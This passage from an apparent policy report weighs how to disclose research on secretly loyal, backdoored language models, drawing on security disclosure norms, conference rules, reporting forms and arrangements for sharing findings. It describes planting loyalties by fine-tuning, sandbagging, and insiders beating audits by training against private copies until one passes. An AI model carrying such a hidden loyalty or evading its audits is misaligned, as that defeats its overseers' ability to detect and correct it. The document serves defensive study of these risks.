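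Withholding research hurts outsiders most when a company makes a reassuring claim about its own defences, because they can't check it. Anthropic reported that its probes detected sleeper agents almost perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probes using 50 new yes-or-no questions and found that they did far worse on other backdoors. They could make this comparison because Anthropic had described its probes and several other groups had described how to make backdoored models. If none of that had been public, customers and regulators would have had only Anthropic's own result. That is still all they have for Anthropic's later audit of three saboteur models, because the company trained those models using internal records that outsiders don't have.

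Withholding a method is easier to justify, despite these drawbacks, when the method would be hard to work out independently. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned small open models with standard techniques, and a competent engineer could probably have devised something similar. Withholding their method would have hindered people trying to check the work more than it would have hindered an insider.

Publishing the training method would be riskier for the first model with a broad loyalty, if someone manages to build one. Far fewer people could reconstruct the method, so an insider would gain much more from reading it. The claim would also alarm governments, which would want it checked. There would then be a good argument for withholding the method and having a second team repeat the work in confidence. That team should probably come from a government institute or a university, because any group that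 includes frontier-company staff already includes potential insiders.

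## Disclosure rules in computer security and how far they fit

Publishing a software flaw raises much the same problem as publishing research on secret loyalties, because a description of the flaw helps people both repair it and exploit it. Security researchers have a standard procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw and then tell the public after a fix or a deadline. This works well for most software but fits secret loyalties poorly, mainly because the people warned early may include the insider who would plant the loyalty.

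### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can read suppliers' confidential quotes in a school district's purchasing software by editing a web address. The researcher confirms that this works every time and writes down the steps. They then work out whether the responsible party is the company that sells the software (the vendor), the maker of a component inside it, or the platform that distributes it. They send that party a private report with a planned publication date. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to customers, and then the researcher publishes the details.

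*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends contacting the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication. If the vendor no longer exists or the flaw affects many companies, researchers can turn to a coordinator, such as a computer emergency response team (CERT) or the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The deadline is a compromise between two simpler policies that Koch, Hartung and colleagues describe in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*. If researchers only report flaws privately, a vendor can ignore the reports, and someone else may find the same flaw and use it. If researchers publish immediately, the vendor has to act, but attackers can use the flaw until the vendor fixes it. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 industry report in which attackers were using more than half of the widely exploited flaws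 within a day of disclosure.

Disclosing a software flaw usually favours defenders because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI may speed up repairs. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems 209 known flaws to repair, and their repairs blocked the known attack on 57–85% of them.

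Blocking one attack doesn't always remove the flaw, though. In another experiment, Heldt and colleagues kept testing after AI agents had stopped the original attack, and a different attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests (about 18%), although some of these tests may have run while the agents were halfway through a repair. Koch and colleagues also cite a study in which attackers exploited patched flaws more than secret ones, presumably because a fix shows where the flaw was and some users never install it. Even so, a software vendor that learns of a flaw can normally do something useful before the deadline.

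### Why planted loyalties fit badly

Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in Alibaba's Qwen models by fine-tuning, which every developer relies on. No patch could prevent this without also preventing useful training, and Alibaba had nothing to repair. An AI company can respond to such a paper with better audits, a tamper-proof record of its training data and tighter limits on who can change a model. These could easily take longer than 90 days, and none is a complete fix.

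Lent and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with LAION-5B, a public dataset that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but that did not fix the models already trained on it. Each developer had to choose between expensive retraining and accepting the risk.

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI when one company controls whatever needs to change. In 2024, researchers who had found a way to steal part of a commercial language model told OpenAI and published only after the company had dealt with the risk. A weak audit is closer to that case than to the LAION-5B case, because a company can replace its audit. A method for planting loyalties, however, works for as long as companies train models in roughly the current way.

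The same attack also works at many companies because frontier developers use similar training methods, so a researcher who wanted to warn everyone affected would have to contact all of them. Thousands of people have downloaded open models that nobody maintains any more. For those models, Lent and colleagues suggest making a best effort to warn users, such as by posting a notice on the website that hosts the model.

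The most serious difference is that a software vendor is normally a victim of the flaw and wants it fixed, whereas the attacker behind a secret loyalty may work for the vendor. The 90-day delay before publication keeps the finding from outsiders, most of whom couldn't retrain a frontier model anyway, but not from the AI company, whose staff could.

Privacy researchers already face a version of this problem. When they find an app that collects data illegally, the company that can stop the collection is also the one breaking the law. According to Koch and colleagues, telling the company may let it avoid a fine, while telling the authorities puts the researcher in the role of an enforcer. One team told only the app developers, to spare them financial harm. Another reported a problem to Google, which could pressure the app's developer.

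The comparison is limited because a privacy researcher has evidence that a particular company did something wrong, while someone who has discovered a way to plant loyalties usually has no suspect. Most people at an AI company who read a report of the method will want to prevent such an attack, so treating the whole company as hostile would be excessive, but relying on the company alone would be unwise.

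### Whom to tell about a failed audit

Suppose a university researcher finds that a popular open-source audit misses a class of secret loyalties, but has shown this only on small open models. Several AI companies and some government buyers rely on the audit, and nobody has a better one yet.

If the researcher reports the result to only one developer, that company can check whether it holds for its own much larger models, which outsiders can't do. But the researcher can't control who at the company reads the report. An engineer on the audit team might be planning an attack, or an executive who wants the audit to stay weak might dismiss the finding as unimportant. The other companies and the government buyers would go on trusting the audit.

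A government body such as UK AISI has no product to protect and has run difficult audits itself. It can put the same question to several companies, which makes it easier to notice when one doesn't answer. But it may have no power to make any of them change their audits. Governments are also not neutral, since *AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely attackers and Banerjee counts senior officials among the plausible principals. Disclosing to institutes in two countries would at least avoid depending on one government.

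Telling several developers at once prevents any single company from suppressing the finding, but it gives the details to more insiders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each company has a 2% chance that someone who reads the report misuses it. If the researcher tells ten companies, the chance of misuse at one or more of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The researcher could instead tell everyone immediately. Government buyers would know exactly what the audit misses, and independent auditors could start work on a replacement. But every technical insider would know too, up to 2,000 people by Banerjee's guess, instead of the few dozen who might read a private report. Because the audit is open source, any insider could have found the weakness by experimenting, but most would never have tried.

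A combination is probably best. The researcher could tell a government institute and all the affected developers on the same day, and set a publication date that none of them can postpone. The researcher could also announce immediately that the audit misses some loyalties, without saying which. A government buyer would then know not to rely on a passing result, but an insider would still have to discover what kind of loyalty the audit misses.

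The researcher should keep to the date even if nobody has built a better audit by then. With a secret loyalty, the people best placed to use the finding may have had it since the first day, and a longer delay extends the time they know more than the company's customers. Keeping to the date might be reckless for a flaw in hospital software that any criminal could exploit. A researcher with a specific reason to suspect a company's leaders should leave that company out of the early warning.

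### What the conferences require

The conferences where researchers publish have rules that influence these choices. Security conferences tightened theirs after several controversies. In one, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, an open-source operating system, without its developers' consent.

USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading security conferences, set detailed requirements for its 2026 meeting, whose topics included backdoors and data poisoning. Every paper needed an ethics appendix that considered everyone the research might affect, both during the work and after publication. Authors had to report flaws to the responsible party as soon as they found them, unless they had convincing reasons to wait. They could withhold code or data that attackers might use before defences were in place. USENIX also acknowledged that not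 publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. Authors must still explain what code, data and models they will release. Before final acceptance, they must publish everything they submitted that can be public, though "adversarial risk" is still an acceptable reason to withhold something. Authors whose papers are accepted in the first round can also ask for an embargo, which delays publication from January until the conference in August.

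The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, sets a firmer deadline. Researchers submitting papers for 2027 must tell vendors about any vulnerability by the time they answer the reviewers' questions, with exceptions only in unusual situations. Anyone presenting a new kind of attack must discuss how others could use it to do harm. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, which can recommend rejecting it. A third conference, ACM CCS, follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy.

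Machine-learning conferences put less weight on disclosure. At NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, ethics reviewers mainly see papers that other reviewers have flagged, and acceptance depends only on the ordinary reviews. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, but such a code would do little to stop an insider who plans to betray an employer.

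A secret-loyalty paper can satisfy all these rules without anyone having considered insiders. The IEEE requirement to notify vendors covers vulnerabilities in deployed systems, not a loyalty planted in a small research model. The requirement to discuss harmful uses applies, but a paper could meet it by discussing criminals who upload tampered models to public websites. USENIX's advice to contact the responsible party suits a vendor that wants its product fixed, but it helps little when that party is suspected of planting the loyalty.

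Confidential review has a related weakness, because it can reveal a secret training method to insiders. USENIX lets authors show reviewers material that the public will never see, which helps reviewers check a paper whose training method is secret. But many of the best-qualified reviewers work at AI companies. The 2027 committee of the IEEE Symposium, for example, includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Conferences bar reviewers who have a conflict of interest with the authors, but they don't screen reviewers for access to frontier models.

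Both security conferences also allow authors to post a paper online during review. Much of the research on secret loyalties has appeared as preprints and blog posts, so a conference that refuses to endorse a paper usually can't keep it from an insider.

### What researchers report doing

How closely researchers follow disclosure rules varies a great deal between fields. Koch and colleagues examined security and privacy papers from ten conferences since 2018. Lent and colleagues looked at 80 papers on attacks against language models, including backdoors, and on defences against those attacks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

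| Type of paper | Papers examined | Reported coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Software security (Koch and colleagues) | 23 | 16, and 1 in part |
| Privacy (Koch and colleagues) | 19 | 4, and 3 in part |
| Language-model security (Lent and colleagues) | 80 | 0 |
| AI agents for cyberattacks (*Recognition Without Mitigation*) | 54 | 1 |

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. Koch and colleagues chose only papers on searches for real flaws or violations. The language-model sample also includes defences and many experiments on old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, where there was nobody obvious to tell. Some authors may also have contacted a company without mentioning it. But some of the language-model papers described attacks on current commercial products, and these didn't report disclosure either. About 17% of the papers on cyberattack agents described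 ways around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider.

Language-model researchers also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Just over half of their papers, 41 of 80, didn't discuss ethics. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse more often than papers on other attacks, so backdoor researchers are at least more aware of the issue. Many of them justified publication by the need to raise awareness.

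### One report for many recipients

Researchers who want to report a flaw in an AI system may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. Some covered only security flaws, and others covered only incidents that had already caused harm. The number of questions in each system ranged from 7 to 53. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' systems too, so a researcher has to notify each company separately.

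Their proposed remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that can send one report to many developers, government agencies and databases. It accepts any kind of flaw and has only six required questions. One early question is whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and the answer determines which questions follow. The researchers developed the form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

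FLARE-AI would make it much easier to warn several developers and a government agency on the same day. It also accepts anonymous reports, which only 3 of the 12 existing systems do. Anonymity matters most to an employee who suspects a colleague or an executive. But when a report names a model, the form automatically adds the model's developer to the recipients. The person reporting makes the final choice of recipients, but someone who suspects the developer's leaders would need to remember to remove the company.

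Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports by default. This protects the form, but each recipient still has a copy of the reports sent to them.

### Comparing the arrangements

Researchers and companies have several ways to limit who learns what. The arrangements differ most in what they give an insider.

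| | Outside attacker | Insider | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full publication** | The method, but no access to a frontier model's training | The method and the list of failed tests, with no record of having read them | Everything needed to repeat the work |
| **Delayed publication** | The same, later | The same, possibly months earlier if their company gets advance notice | The same, later |
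| **Findings without methods** | News that the attack is possible | The list of failed tests, and perhaps enough to reconstruct the method | A warning, but no way to repeat the training |
| **Access for vetted researchers** | Very little, unless someone leaks it | Everything, if they or a close colleague pass the vetting | Everything for those accepted, and little for the rest |
| **Secrecy about a company's own audits** | Nothing | Nothing for most staff, but everything for those who run or oversee the audits | Nothing |

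Full publication gives independent auditors the most information, but it also gives all of it to an insider at no personal risk. Lent and colleagues argue for releasing working code in suitable cases, because attackers will always find time to rebuild a method and overworked defenders may not. Their argument is persuasive when the defenders are thousands of small organisations. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they have the resources to rebuild a method from a description, so released code would mainly benefit university groups and government auditors.

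Delaying publication is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to improve defences. If a paper shows that an audit is weak, companies can replace the audit or add a second one. But defences may not improve in 90 days if the paper describes a new way to plant a loyalty, and insiders who see the advance notice gain a period when few outsiders know what to look for.

Publishing findings without methods still warns the public and makes the attack harder to copy. It protects best against engineers who could follow published instructions but couldn't work out the method themselves. Its main drawback is that nobody else can repeat the training to check the result.

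Vetted access could reduce that drawback by letting selected outsiders repeat the training, but it is hard to decide whom to exclude. A rule against anyone who can alter a frontier model would keep out the insiders who matter most, along with many of the field's leading researchers. A less drastic option is to admit them under their own names and record which files each person opens, so that investigators could later check the record.

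A single project can also use different ones of these arrangements for different parts of its work. For example, a laboratory could publish the list of failed audits after a short delay and give the training method only to vetted researchers.

### Audits that nobody outside can check

A company can also keep its own defences secret, even from most of its staff. Davidson's Forethought note suggests this for data filters and audits, if attackers turn out to benefit a lot from practising against them.

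Suppose an audit catches 90% of planted loyalties. An insider with one attempt and no copy of the audit has a 10% chance of getting past it. An insider with a private copy can keep training new versions until one passes, which takes ten versions on average if each has an independent 10% chance. The audit then offers no protection against the version the insider uses.

Davidson doesn't assume that real audits are this easy to beat. He proposes experiments in which one team tries to plant a loyalty while another team's filters and audits stay fixed. If the attackers fail, they get more help, including practice against those defences. If they then succeed, the defenders hide some details and try again. Before companies take on the extra burden of secrecy, he wants evidence that it is necessary and that it helps.

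Security researchers call this kind of defence security through obscurity, and they have largely rejected it. Lent and colleagues give the usual reasons: secrets are hard to keep, they create a false sense of safety, and they conflict with scientific openness. A false sense of safety is a particular danger with secret audits, because outsiders can't tell a strong one from a weak one. If a company had secretly run audits as unreliable as those in the sandbagging game and announced that its models had passed, customers would have had no reason to doubt the result.

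Secrecy also protects against some insiders much better than others. An ordinary engineer who doesn't know what the audit tests can't practise evading it, but the people who run the audit can, and so can an executive with the authority to see it. If the executive is the attacker, secrecy mainly hides the audit's weaknesses from employees and outsiders who might have objected.

An outside body could make a secret audit at least partly checkable. A government institute could have loyalties planted in some copies of a company's model, mix these with clean copies, and ask the company's auditors to find the altered copies without telling them how many there are. The institute would then publish how many the auditors caught and how many clean copies they wrongly flagged. The results would show customers how well the audit works and potential attackers how likely they are to be caught, without revealing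 the tests. The company could publish its old tests once it had replaced them.

This would require the company's cooperation, and a good score would show only that its auditors are competent. A chief executive who wanted a loyal model could have them audit a clean version and deploy another. To guard against that, the institute would have to run its own tests on the deployed model.
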